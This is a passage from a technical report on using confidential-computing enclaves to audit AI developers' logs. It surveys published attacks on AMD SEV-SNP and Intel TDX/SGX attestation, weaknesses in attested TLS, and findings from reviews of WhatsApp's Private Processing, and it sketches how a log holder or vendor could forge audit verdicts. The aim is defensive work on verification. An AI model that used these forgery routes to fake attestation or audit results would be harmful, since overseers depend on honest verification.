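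It therefore hashes s 255 − v times. Version 5 receives s hashed 250 times. It can hash this once more to obtain the seed for version 4, but it would have to reverse the hash function to obtain the seed for version 6. So an attacker who takes over old firmware cannot sign as newer firmware unless they find s itself.

Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from an EPYC 7413, a processor in the 7003 series ("Milan"), without physical access. They first used an attack they call MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021, to run their own code on the secure processor. They then used a second attack, BadFuse, to extract the seed. With the seed, a host can compute the signing key for every firmware version, including patched versions and those that AMD has yet to release.

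According to AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, the first attack is a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is not possible on newer firmware. Shen and Qin reported BadFuse in April 2026, and AMD replied that no action was necessary because BadFuse depended on MilanLaunchy. Newer firmware does not protect an auditor when the log holder owns the machine, because the log holder can install the old firmware, extract the seed, and return to the current version before the audit. The seed is fixed in the chip, so the stolen copy still works after later updates.

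Until AMD has a remedy, an auditor should not accept attestation quotes from EPYC 7003 processors that the log holder has controlled. The auditor can check the processor generation remotely because the certificate chain shows it. A machine at a large cloud company is less of a concern if the log holder has never been able to change its firmware.

### The attacks compared

The table groups the attacks by their most serious demonstrated effect on an audit and includes two more from 2025. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) recovered keys and passwords from SEV-SNP machines. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) corrupted the same ownership table as Fabricked and could also forge attestation values.

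| Attack and year of publication | Product | What the attacker controlled | What the attacker obtained | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exposed data** | | | | |
| Downfall, 2023 | SGX | A program on the same core | Enclave data | Microcode |
| Heracles, 2025 | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Memory contents, keys, passwords | Hidden ciphertext on newer chips |
| CVE-2025-30513, 2026 | TDX | Hypervisor, if migration is allowed | All enclave memory | New TDX module |
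| Skyfall, 2026 | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Enclave data | Microcode |
| **Changed computation** | | | | |
| Plundervolt, 2019 | SGX | Operating system | Keys, calculation errors | BIOS and microcode |
| CacheWarp, 2023 | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Control of programs in the enclave | Microcode |
| CVE-2024-56161, 2025 | SEV-SNP | Administrator rights | Ability to load its own microcode | Microcode and firmware |
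| BadAML, 2025 | Confidential virtual machines | Hypervisor | Code in the guest's kernel | Stronger isolation inside the guest |
| StackWarp, 2026 | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Control of programs in the enclave, keys | Microcode |
| **Forged quotes** | | | | |
| Foreshadow, 2018 | SGX | Operating system | Memory contents, attestation key | Microcode and new keys |
| ÆPIC Leak, 2022 | SGX | Administrator rights | Enclave data, attestation key | Microcode and software updates |
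| RMPocalypse, 2025 | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Memory access, false measurement | Firmware |
| Fabricked, 2026 | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor and UEFI | Memory access, false measurement | Firmware |
| BreakFAST, 2026 | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Memory access, false attestation | Firmware |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse, 2026 | SEV-SNP on EPYC 7003 | Hypervisor and stored firmware | Root seed for all signing keys | None for a stolen seed |
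| Staleus, 2026 | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Memory access, false attestation | See AMD's advisory |
| Mior, 2026 | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor and BIOS | Memory access, false attestation | Firmware |

### Unsound, or examined and patched

Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least eight software attacks that gave the host of an SEV-SNP machine control over an enclave's computation or attestation. One conclusion is that the technology is unsound, because fixes have often closed one route and left a similar one open, as Mior and Skyfall illustrate. Flaws can also go unpublished for years. StackWarp affects processors going back to the first Zen generation of 2017. A chip must also enforce the same memory access rules across many components, and each new connection between them is another chance for a mistake.

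People are also examining the technology closely and repairing the flaws they find. AMD had fixes for Fabricked on its main server processors four months before the public learned of it. In February, AMD (2026) published a bulletin about flaws that its own audits and those of outside firms had found. One had a severity score of 8.7, well above the score for Fabricked. Google and Intel did a similar review of TDX. A product without published flaws may not have had this kind of scrutiny.

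The second view seems about right for a cloud customer, who mainly needs known holes closed before outsiders can use them. It reassures an auditor much less. If a company forged its verdict in February, a patch in April protects later audits but doesn't change what the auditor already concluded. For most of the time from August 2025 to November 2026, AMD and at least one research group knew of a way to forge SEV-SNP attestation that had not been made public. An auditor should assume that other such flaws exist at any given time.

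A dishonest log holder would still have to find one of these vulnerabilities. Fabricked needed only a few hundred lines of code, but the researchers first had to work out undocumented parts of the chip and the UEFI. Most companies could not do this themselves, but a large AI developer could hire people who can, and AI systems that are good at finding vulnerabilities may make the work easier. Once attack code is public, as it is for Fabricked and BadFuse, any log holder with an unpatched machine can use it with far less effort.

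The number of published attacks is a poor way to compare vendors, because AMD's longer list may partly reflect its greater openness. AMD published parts of its secure processor's firmware in August 2023, as Tom Dohrmann noted in a 2024 Black Hat talk, and he found several flaws in it. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to study Intel's equivalent of the routing checks but gave up because Intel does not document them. Google reviewers had earlier found no weakness in how TDX handles a malicious UEFI, but they said the missing source code and specifications were a problem.

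A simple count also treats very different attacks as equal, so extracting a few bytes of a key counts the same as stealing the root seed. Several papers can also describe variants of one weakness. AMD, for example, considers PowerHooK, which recovers parts of keys from a processor's power readings, another way of exploiting known vulnerabilities. The count does establish a minimum number of exploitable flaws. A host that knew of one could have used it, but the count does not show whether any host did. The published work comes from laboratories, and Schlüter and colleagues did not try Fabricked on rented cloud machines, partly because doing so might have damaged the machines.

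All the attacks in the table target CPUs, but they also matter for an LLM judge on a GPU because the judge depends on the confidential virtual machine on the CPU. A host that controls this virtual machine can withhold the 12 sessions or replace the verdict without attacking the GPU.

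## Physical attacks by whoever holds the machine

Vendors can usually repair software flaws like those behind Fabricked with an update. In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that exploit the way server processors encrypt memory, which a software update cannot change. All three require somebody to open the server and attach a device to it. A cloud company's guards and locked doors make this difficult, but a log holder that runs the audit in its own data centre has physical access to the server.

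### Encryption that repeats itself

Current Intel servers, like SEV-SNP, always produce the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address under one key. A host can exploit this repetition on SEV-SNP, and in *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) names it as a major root cause of the physical attacks.

Intel (2025) acknowledges that an attacker who sees the ciphertext often enough can build a dictionary matching ciphertexts to values. AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide ciphertext from the host's software, but a device connected between the processor and the memory modules still captures it.

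The encryption also doesn't prevent replay. If someone returns an old ciphertext from the same address, the processor decrypts it as if it were current, which rolls back memory rather than a disk. In the January audit, a host could in principle use this to undo the write that records the first forbidden session, much as with CacheWarp.

### What Intel gave up for speed and size

The first SGX processors had stronger protection. They varied the encryption with every write, so writing the same data twice produced different ciphertext. They also detected old data with a tree of counters and check values, and kept the top of the tree on the chip, where an attacker could not change it.

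*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains why Intel dropped the tree for servers. The tree took up memory, and it slowed programs down because the processor had to fetch several levels of it for an access to protected memory. Each additional level let the tree protect eight times as much memory. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), Intel wanted to go from 512 MB to 1 TB, a 2,048-fold increase that would have taken four more levels.

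Log audits benefit from the extra memory because a language model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, needs about 4 GB and would not have fit in 512 MB.

Johnson and colleagues, who work for Intel, also listed the protections lost in the server version. It still protects against software that tries to change or replay memory, but not against hardware that does so. It keeps data confidential from a hardware attacker only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once. Intel published this in March 2021, more than four years before the attacks.

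### What the three attacks achieved

In each attack, the researchers placed a device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot. The WireTap and TEE.fail devices only observe memory traffic, while the Battering RAM device redirects it.

| Attack | Memory | Products | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX | Under $1,000 | Attestation key, forged SGX quotes |
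| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, replay of old contents |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, forged SGX and TDX quotes, signing keys from an AMD enclave |

Battering RAM comes from a team that had already broken AMD's protections in 2024 with an attack named BadRAM. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the new device gets past the fixes that Intel and AMD made afterwards. Intel's servers check at start-up that no two addresses lead to the same place in memory. According to the researchers' description in The Hacker News (2025), the device behaves normally at first and redirects addresses only once the attacker flips a switch, so the start-up check would find nothing wrong.

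TEE.fail extended these attacks to DDR5, the memory that the newest servers use. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They consider the attack feasible for hobbyists. The attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel, which a server's owner already has.

Researchers extracted the Intel-certified signing key of a fully updated Intel server by observing the server sign a single attestation quote. With the key, they could sign quotes for any program, or for no program at all. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack took about 15 minutes and that a forged TDX quote with nonsensical measurements passed verification at "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level.

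Because NVIDIA's confidential mode depends on the CPU's enclave, the researchers could also combine a forged TDX quote with a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer. They ran a notebook program and a front end for a language model without enclave protection, and both passed attestation. The host of an LLM judge could similarly use a different model and still present valid attestations from both vendors.

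On AMD's Zen 5 processors, researchers extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine running OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. The attack worked even though the machine had AMD's ciphertext hiding and the OpenSSL code ran in constant time. Constant-time code, which AMD recommends as a defense against observation by the host, therefore does not protect a key from someone who has attached a device to the memory connection.

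### The vendors' replies

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption is not meant to protect against such attacks and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public list of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer attack and lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors.

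Intel points to a partial defence, an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. The processor stores a short check value with each 64 bytes of memory and uses it to detect altered data. The check values take up space that would otherwise be used for error correction, so the memory becomes somewhat less reliable. The mode can help against redirection like that used in Battering RAM. It does not stop TEE.fail, because that attack doesn't alter the data in memory. Intel's table of protections also lists "No" for replay by a physical attacker, with or without the integrity mode.

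Developers of an audit image could also protect its signing key sk by mixing in fresh random values before each write, the remedy already suggested for SEV-SNP. They could not protect the key that Intel certifies this way, because it belongs to Intel's attestation software.

Little has changed in 2026. Intel (2026) revised its paper on memory protections in April, but the revision history lists only updated definitions of the encryption keys. Researchers are working on replacements. *SecScale* (2024) proposes a way to restore replay protection for large enclaves. *YAVIN* (2026) authenticates traffic over an untrusted memory connection, but it is designed for small devices at the edge of a network, not for servers. Sakurai (September 2026) considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic.

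Intel and AMD's exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable for a company that rents a server in a guarded data centre and mainly fears other software on it. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use enclaves precisely to avoid having to trust the operator. An audit on the log holder's own machine is one of them, because the auditor is worried about the log holder, who has physical access to the machine.

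### The audit on the log holder's own machine

If the January audit had used an Intel TDX server, the company could have extracted the machine's key once, removed the device and closed the server's case. It could then have forged a quote each month with the agreed measurement and the auditor's nonce, without running the query. The forgeries would have passed verification until somebody suspected the theft and Intel revoked the key.

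The company used an AMD machine. Sakurai names SGX and TDX as designs that hold the attestation key in main memory, and Chuang and colleagues do not report extracting AMD's attestation key. The log holder could instead try to take sk and use it to sign "false" itself, as it could after a software attack that reads memory.

Few companies could have found Fabricked themselves, but TEE.fail needs only cheap equipment and a hobbyist's skills. The auditor also had less excuse for not knowing about TEE.fail, because the researchers had published it the previous October.

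Some blockchain networks had the same problem because they let anyone join who could present a valid quote. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had other controls on who could operate a machine or added them afterwards. These networks have money at stake and do not accept a quote from an unknown machine as sufficient. An auditor should not accept one as sufficient from a machine in the log holder's sole custody either.

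### Sealing the machine

If the log holder insists on keeping its logs on its own premises, the auditor could have the server locked in a sealed case, monitored by cameras and inspected regularly. Elod, a user on Intel's support forum who was assessing TEE.fail for an organisation, asked whether a physical audit and a lock could ensure that nobody had taken the key before the server was sealed.

On Intel servers, a factory reset helps because it gives the machine a new identity. A key stolen before the reset still matches the old identity, which the auditor can refuse. An AMD chip's root seed is fixed, so the auditor would do better to buy the server and keep it sealed whenever the log holder has it. In both cases, the auditor should record the chip's identifier when the machine is sealed and accept quotes only from that chip. Otherwise the log holder could leave the sealed machine untouched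 and run the audit on another one.

Monthly inspections can't prevent an attack that takes 15 minutes. They can reveal it afterward, but only if nobody can open the case without leaving a trace. If an inspector found a broken seal, the auditor would have to discard every result since the previous inspection. The auditor would also have to stop accepting that machine's quotes, because a stolen key keeps working after somebody repairs the seal. Relying on inspections also means trusting the inspectors, the maker of the seals and everyone who handled the server before delivery.

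### Choosing another host

If the auditor hosts the machine, the log holder faces the same attacks. A dishonest auditor could extract the key to the logs for less than $1,000 and read all of them. It could also learn which records a query accesses. Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that a device on the memory bus can follow a program's memory accesses in fine detail, because the processor does not encrypt the addresses.

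A third party with no interest in the result avoids both problems. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) relies on a cloud company's concern for its reputation and revenue to deter it from attacking its own servers. An attack would also involve several people, who would have to bring in the equipment, get past the guards and work on a running machine. The essay on permissionless TEEs notes that a cloud company has less conspicuous ways to attack, such as changing the firmware that starts the virtual machine.

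This argument depends on the cloud company being neutral. Google could not credibly host an audit of its own agents, and a cloud company might hesitate to produce evidence against one of its largest customers. The auditor should at least be a party to the hosting contract, so that the log holder is not the host's only client. A smaller hosting firm chosen by both sides may have fewer conflicts of interest, but it probably has weaker physical security.

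Governments can also compel a host to cooperate. The Ritual engineer gives the example of national security letters, in which the US government demands records and forbids the recipient to tell the customer. It issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. Such compulsion mainly threatens the confidentiality of the logs, and a company with customers abroad may reasonably object to a host in a particular country.

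Running the query with two independent hosts would expose a false result if at least one were honest, because the answers would differ. But each extra host raises the risk of a leak, as with audits on several vendors' hardware. The comparison also works better for ordinary code than for an LLM judge, which may give different answers even when both hosts are honest.

### Proving where the enclave runs

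An ordinary quote identifies the chip and the code but not where the machine is. The log holder could claim to use a cloud company's server while running the audit on a machine on its own premises. According to the same essay, Google's TDX and SEV-SNP quotes carried no signature tying the machine to Google's data centres, although work on this was reportedly under way. Anyone could run Google's published firmware at home and obtain a similar-looking quote. Microsoft's and Amazon's attestations do include the operator's signature.

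Rezabek and colleagues call their solution Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It uses a TPM, the security chip described earlier for its counters, or a virtual version of one:

1. The cloud company certifies the TPM's main key and thereby vouches that the server is in its data centre.
2. The enclave's TDX quote confirms the key with which the TPM signs its own measurements.
3. The auditor checks that the start-up measurements from the TPM match those in the quote, and follows one certificate chain to Intel and the other to the cloud company.

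The matching defeats a relay attack, in which the log holder rents a genuine cloud server, obtains the proof of location there, and presents that proof alongside a quote from its own machine. If the company rents a whole physical server, DCEA also measures the hypervisor, so the auditor can detect whether it has been modified. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Intel servers in Google's cloud. The prototype would not have worked for the January audit, because SEV-SNP lacks the registers that record measurements after launch.

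Other methods link the chip's identifier, or a special signing key, to an organisation. AMD can issue a cloud company a key called a VLEK, which signs reports in place of the chip's own key and shows which company the reports come from. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a joint register of chips and their locations. Sakurai's TEE Anchor lets any organisation sign the identifiers of the chips it manages.

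| Method | Works with | Whom the auditor must also trust |
|---|---|---|
| DCEA | TDX | The cloud company and the TPM |
| VLEK | SEV-SNP | The cloud company |
| POE | SGX, TDX | The machine's owner |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Chips in its register | The members who inspect machines and vote on entries |
| TEE Anchor | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP, Arm CCA | The organisation that signs |

Sakurai measured about 5 milliseconds of extra verification time for TEE Anchor on Intel machines and cites 300 to 550 milliseconds for the TPM's part of DCEA. The difference doesn't matter for a monthly audit. His stronger objection to DCEA is that the TPM adds a component with its own flaws, and researchers have attacked TPM keys without physical access.

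A proof of ownership helps only if the auditor trusts the owner. If the January log holder signed a POE for its own server, that would only confirm that the company could open the server's case. TEE Anchor fits an audit better because a regulator or inspector could sign the identifiers of machines it has examined, including a sealed one on the log holder's premises. TEE Anchor also covers the AMD hardware in the January example.

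None of these methods detects a physical attack by the trusted organisation's own staff. Sakurai leaves that threat out of scope and makes the organisation responsible for its buildings and suppliers. The auditor and the log holder therefore have to judge the host's guards, staff and business interests as carefully as its certificates.

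## Security reviews of deployed confidential AI services

An enclave on sound hardware can still fail if its software trusts a file from the host or its users accept an attestation quote they should reject. The best public evidence of such faults comes from reviews of WhatsApp's Private Processing, which summarises users' messages with a language model running in enclaves and is meant to prevent WhatsApp's owner, Meta, from reading them. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires that any tampering either stop the service or become publicly discoverable.

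### The Trail of Bits review

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a security review that Meta hired Trail of Bits to do before the service launched. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025, with full access to the source code and to running machines. They assumed that Meta's own engineers might be attackers, much as an auditor has to assume that a log holder might be. The service runs on AMD SEV-SNP processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which an audit with an LLM judge could also use.

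The consultants found no sign that Meta could read messages during processing or that it kept them afterwards. They did find 28 problems:

| | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| All findings | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

### Settings outside the measurement

At least four of the findings concern data that the host supplies and the measurement does not cover. In the clearest case, the enclave read settings and certificates from a disk image supplied by the host after the hardware had measured the code. One file on this disk set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD makes a program load an extra file of code first. An engineer could put malicious code on the disk, name it "evil.json" so that the enclave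 copied it along with the genuine files, and set LD_PRELOAD to load it. The code would then run with full privileges, and the quote would still show the correct measurement.

In the January audit, the log holder could use this method to replace the query with a program that always answers "false". Meta's fix was to accept only a fixed set of variables with short values and no unusual characters. That would not be enough for an audit, because an ordinary-looking setting can also change the answer. For example, if the host supplied the audit's end date, it could enter January 30 instead of January 31. Any setting that affects the result should therefore be in the measured image or in the signed result.

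Another high-severity finding was the weakness that BadAML exploits in the host's hardware tables. The consultants invented a fake device whose start-up routine wrote a value they chose into the enclave's memory. Meta now uses a bootloader that compares the tables with a hash in the measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that an enclave must either measure any given piece of data or treat it as hostile.

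Meta hashed the contents of its model files and prompts in alphabetical order by name, but left the names out of the hash. Suppose the enclave hashed a January log this way, with one file per day. The log holder could rename the 31 January file to 1 February. The order and contents would stay the same, so the hash would still match, but a query that selects January's files by date would miss the last day. Rowstron's corpus hash prevents this because it covers the file names. Meta has not changed its method, and argues that its model files and prompts cannot run code in the enclave.

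When the consultants altered a file so that it no longer matched its published hash, the checking program reported an error, but the main service started anyway. The enclaves also switched on the GPU's confidential mode without verifying the GPU's attestation. A device impersonating an H100 could have recorded the messages, and in a log audit it could also return made-up verdicts. Meta fixed both faults.

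### Accepting the wrong quote

The WhatsApp app checks the enclave's attestation quote before it sends any messages. Security consultants found three serious gaps in this check, and an auditor's software could easily have the same ones.

- Age. The quote contained no nonce from the app. Someone who broke into one enclave once could copy its key and quote and impersonate it from then on, using an ordinary computer.
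- Patch level. The app believed the firmware version stated in the report, which compromised firmware can falsify. AMD also writes the version into the certificate for the signing key, where the firmware cannot change it. The app did not compare the two.
- Origin. The app accepted a quote from any genuine AMD chip. Signing keys that researchers extracted from some chips are freely available online, and AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips with a validity of seven years.

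The last gap is especially serious for an audit because a log holder could download a leaked key and use it to sign a quote containing the agreed measurement and the auditor's nonce, without attacking any hardware.

Meta now adds a nonce and checks the patch level against the certificate. It has only partly closed the last gap, by publishing a hash of each chip's certificate in an outside register. Outsiders can check the register for keys known to be stolen, but cannot verify that the listed chips are intact. Hess and colleagues advise against AMD's VLEK, a signing key that identifies a cloud company rather than an individual chip, because an attacker could extract it from one compromised processor and a register of chips would not reveal the misuse.

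### A genuine quote from the wrong connection

Meta's nonce is a disputed remedy. The app connects to the enclave with TLS, the protocol that also protects web traffic. In the opening exchange, the handshake, the two sides agree on secret session keys. Attested TLS adds a quote so that the client knows what software is at the other end. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) argues that the client can verify a genuine enclave and still send its data to another machine.

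Suppose a log holder wants to send its January log to an enclave at a cloud company, and an attacker controls the network between them. If the quote contains only the client's nonce, a relay attack works as follows:

1. The log holder opens a connection and sends a nonce. The attacker's machine answers.
2. The attacker opens its own connection to the real enclave and passes on the nonce.
3. The enclave returns a genuine quote containing the nonce, and the attacker forwards it.
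4. The log holder finds nothing wrong with the quote and sends a million sessions, encrypted for the attacker's machine.

Including the enclave's public key in the quote stops this simple version of the attack, because the attacker lacks the matching private key. But if the private key leaks, for instance through a software bug, the attacker can use it to impersonate the enclave.

Sardar used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks, to model seven ways of tying the quote to the connection. The quote contained one of two kinds of nonce, the enclave's public key, a value derived early in the handshake, or a combination of these. None of the seven prevented relay attacks. He names Meta's service, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI and a test implementation by the Confidential Computing Consortium as vulnerable.

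NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* describes a flaw in Cocos AI, a system for running AI in enclaves, that affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware. To exploit it, an attacker must first extract the enclave's temporary TLS key. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 and classes the attack as complex and requiring local access. In July, Sardar (2026) announced five more vulnerability records, three with a severity of 9.1, that he was still disclosing to those affected.

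Meta's exposure is harder to judge because descriptions of its attestation quote differ. Sardar lists the quote as containing only the TLS nonce, which would allow the simple relay. Hess and colleagues say the quote already contained a hash of the enclave's public key when Meta added the nonce. If the quote has both, an attacker would also need to steal the enclave's private key.

### Attesting after the handshake

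The proposed repair is to produce the quote after the handshake, when both sides have the final session keys. The enclave derives a value from the completed handshake and includes it in the quote, and the client computes the same value and compares. Sardar states the goal roughly as follows:

if the client accepts quote e in a session with secret x, and the enclave issued e in a session with secret y, then x = y

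An attacker in the middle has one session with the client and another with the enclave. The two sessions have different secrets, so the enclave's quote doesn't match the client's session, even if the attacker has stolen the enclave's TLS key. A quote sent during the handshake can't fully provide this protection, because the keys that protect the data depend on messages sent after it.

Sardar reports no known attacks on attestation after the handshake, though this does not prove that none exist. Trail of Bits now recommends attesting after the handshake.

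Press coverage went further than the research, with SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* connecting the finding to doubts about confidential computing as a whole. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replies that the flaw lies in one way of linking a quote to a connection and leaves the hardware's root of trust intact. He is an executive at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software and says its own design already reflects the fix. His technical point is sound, since the quote in a relay attack is genuine, but intact hardware does not protect a log holder whose records reach the wrong machine.

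The January protocol ties the quote to the public key pk and both nonces, much as Cocos AI did. When the log holder runs the enclave, a relay attack can hardly expose its logs to anyone new. If a cloud company or the auditor hosts the enclave, the log holder should require a quote made after the handshake and send the decryption key only within that session. This protects against a brief key leak, but not against an attacker who can keep reading the enclave's memory, which also holds the logs.

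### Reproducible builds, public logs and small images

A correct quote over a secure connection doesn't show what the measured image does. A reproducible build lets both sides work this out from the source code, but file dates, compiler versions and downloaded components can easily make two builds differ.

Meta's images were not reproducible. Hess and colleagues illustrate the risk with the firmware that starts the enclave, which someone at Meta compiled by hand. The firmware checks a 32-byte hash of each program it loads next, but an engineer could change it to compare only the first four bytes. Finding a malicious program that matches four bytes takes about 4.3 billion attempts, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. The altered firmware would pass every normal test, and outside researchers would probably never notice. Meta has since automated its builds and tied them to recorded source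 code, but outsiders still cannot reproduce the complete image.

Public logs of released images are a partial substitute. Meta sends the measurement of each new image to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which enters it in a register and signs a proof. The WhatsApp app connects only to enclaves that have such a proof. Meta therefore cannot secretly give one user a special version, and researchers can examine every version on the list, although being listed does not show that an image is harmless. Apple takes the same approach with Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. It publishes the server images, and its devices send data only to servers whose software appears in a public log.

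The reviewers found that WhatsApp's app accepted proofs from test registers that nobody monitored and proofs for old enclave images with known flaws. Meta fixed both problems, and proofs for enclave images now expire after three weeks. The register's entries are still not linked in a hash chain, so Cloudflare, which runs the register, could show two researchers different histories. Meta discloses its model weights only to reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

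Hess and colleagues call the aim "eventual transparency", meaning that malicious code may run for a time as long as someone is likely to discover it later. An auditor needs more than that, because the audit's verdict may already have had consequences by then. The auditor and the log holder should agree on the enclave image before the audit. A public log of images is still useful if several auditors use the same image, because they can check that a log holder has not given one of them a different version.

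Both tasks are easier with a small image. Meta's image contained a driver for a type of network switch the enclave had no apparent need for, and it left communication ports open for a keyboard and other devices. A malicious host can pretend to be any device the image supports and try to exploit a bug in that device's driver. The January image only has to read an encrypted disk, exchange messages and request quotes, so the two sides could remove nearly all other drivers.

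In a monthly audit, the auditor also needs to be able to change the query without repeating the whole review. Meta considered separating a stable base image from the applications that run on it and measuring each separately. An auditor and a log holder could do the same and review only the new query each month. But Hess and colleagues warn that an application that breaks out of its container could make the base image report a false measurement of that application.

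### What a review of a finished product can miss

Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's Private Processing as it was in early 2025 and later spent five engineer-days checking the fixes. The code review concentrated on message summaries, but Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* also covers web search. Trail of Bits did not test physical attacks or examine AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware, so it could not have found a processor flaw such as Fabricked.

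Reviewers can also miss a fault in something they examined. The consultants recommended the nonce and approved Meta's fix but missed the relay problem. Sardar attributes the oversight to the absence of formal methods such as ProVerif. However, a formal analysis would not have found the LD_PRELOAD problem unless the model had included the settings disk.

A second firm, NCC Group, reviewed the same service. Heise's *Writing Help* counts 21 findings in NCC Group's report and 49 across both firms' reports. NCC Group (2025) says that no such review could be exhaustive, even with more time.

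The reviewers mainly asked whether Meta could read messages or single out a user. An auditor also needs to know whether the host can drop records or change an answer, which requires different tests. WhatsApp's users have to accept that Meta writes the app that checks Meta's enclaves, but an auditor should not use checking software from the log holder.

### Checks before accepting a quote

In the January audit, both sides first verify AMD's certificates and the signature on the report. The remaining checks protect them against different things:

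| Check | Auditor | Log holder |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The identifier in AMD's certificate belongs to a machine the auditor has approved | If someone else hosts the enclave, the identifier belongs to that host's machine |
| Patch level | The certificate and the report agree, and the version meets the agreed minimum | The same |
| Enclave settings | Debug mode and migration are off, so the host cannot use them to alter the run | The same settings, so that nobody can use them to read the log |
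| Measurement | It equals M, and M includes the right query and approved list | It equals M, and M includes the output filter |
| Later inputs | The image or the signed result fixes every setting, file name and model that affects the answer | No later input can change the filter or add a way to send data out |
| Freshness | The quote contains the auditor's nonce | The quote contains the log holder's nonce |
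| Connection | The key pk in the quote is the one that signs the result | The quote belongs to the session that will carry the decryption key |
| GPU, if there is a judge | The measured code verifies the GPU and stops if this fails | The same |

The chip's identifier has to come from the certificate, because compromised firmware could write a different one into the report. The two sides also need to set a cutoff date for the minimum patch level. On 2 February 2026, for example, they could require the newest firmware that AMD had released by 15 January, so that the log holder had time to install it.

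Both sides should also test whether their software rejects bad input. Trail of Bits believes such negative tests would have caught many of the faults at Meta. Before the first audit, the auditor could give its checking program an old nonce, an outdated patch level and a quote from an unapproved chip. The two sides could then start the enclave with a changed settings file and a log that does not match its hash. Each test should end without a signed result.

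## What must be taken on trust from the hardware vendor

An auditor who runs every check on an attestation quote still depends on the company that made the processor. That company holds the root key behind the certificates, writes the firmware that produces the attestation report, and publishes the bulletins that list which versions are safe. Tests on a finished chip can reveal faults in all of these but cannot show there are none.

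### Who can make a valid key

AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) lists a separate root key for each product line. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify signing keys under such a root can produce valid reports for any measurement without having the chip.

Suppose someone with access to AMD's certificate service wanted to help the January log holder. The forgery would take three steps:

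1. The helper generates a key pair and certifies it under the identifier of the chip in the log holder's machine.
2. The helper uses this key to sign a report with the agreed measurement M, both nonces and a public key pk that the log holder has supplied.
3. The log holder signs "false" with the matching secret key and includes the genuine hash h of the January log.

All the auditor's checks succeed, including the comparison with the list of approved chips, even though no enclave has run. If the auditor hosts the machine, the same attack works against the log holder, which would send its decryption key to a program that can read all the logs.

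The auditor could record the chip's public key when the machine is sealed and reject any other key for the same firmware. This would expose a newly invented key, but perhaps not a forgery by AMD. According to the IETF, an internet standards body, AMD certifies a chip's key separately for each firmware version, so AMD probably keeps the secret from which the chip derives those keys. For VLEKs, the keys that identify a cloud company, the secret comes from outside the chip by design. The confidential computing company enclaive says they are derived from a seed that AMD's key service holds.

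According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, Intel gives each chip two root keys and keeps a copy of only one. Intel also told a forum user, essencejay, that it does not keep the other, though nobody outside the company can verify this. Heise says the key that Intel certifies for attestation depends on both, so Intel's copy alone should not be enough to recreate it. But Intel issues the certificates, so it could certify a key it had made up itself.

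### What a closed design can hide

Fabricked made genuine AMD hardware report the measurement of an image that was not running. The flaw was accidental, but a vendor could deliberately build in the same behaviour and trigger it only when the host supplies a secret number. If the number had 128 bits, trying every value at a billion per second would take about 10²² years, so the auditor would not find the backdoor by testing.

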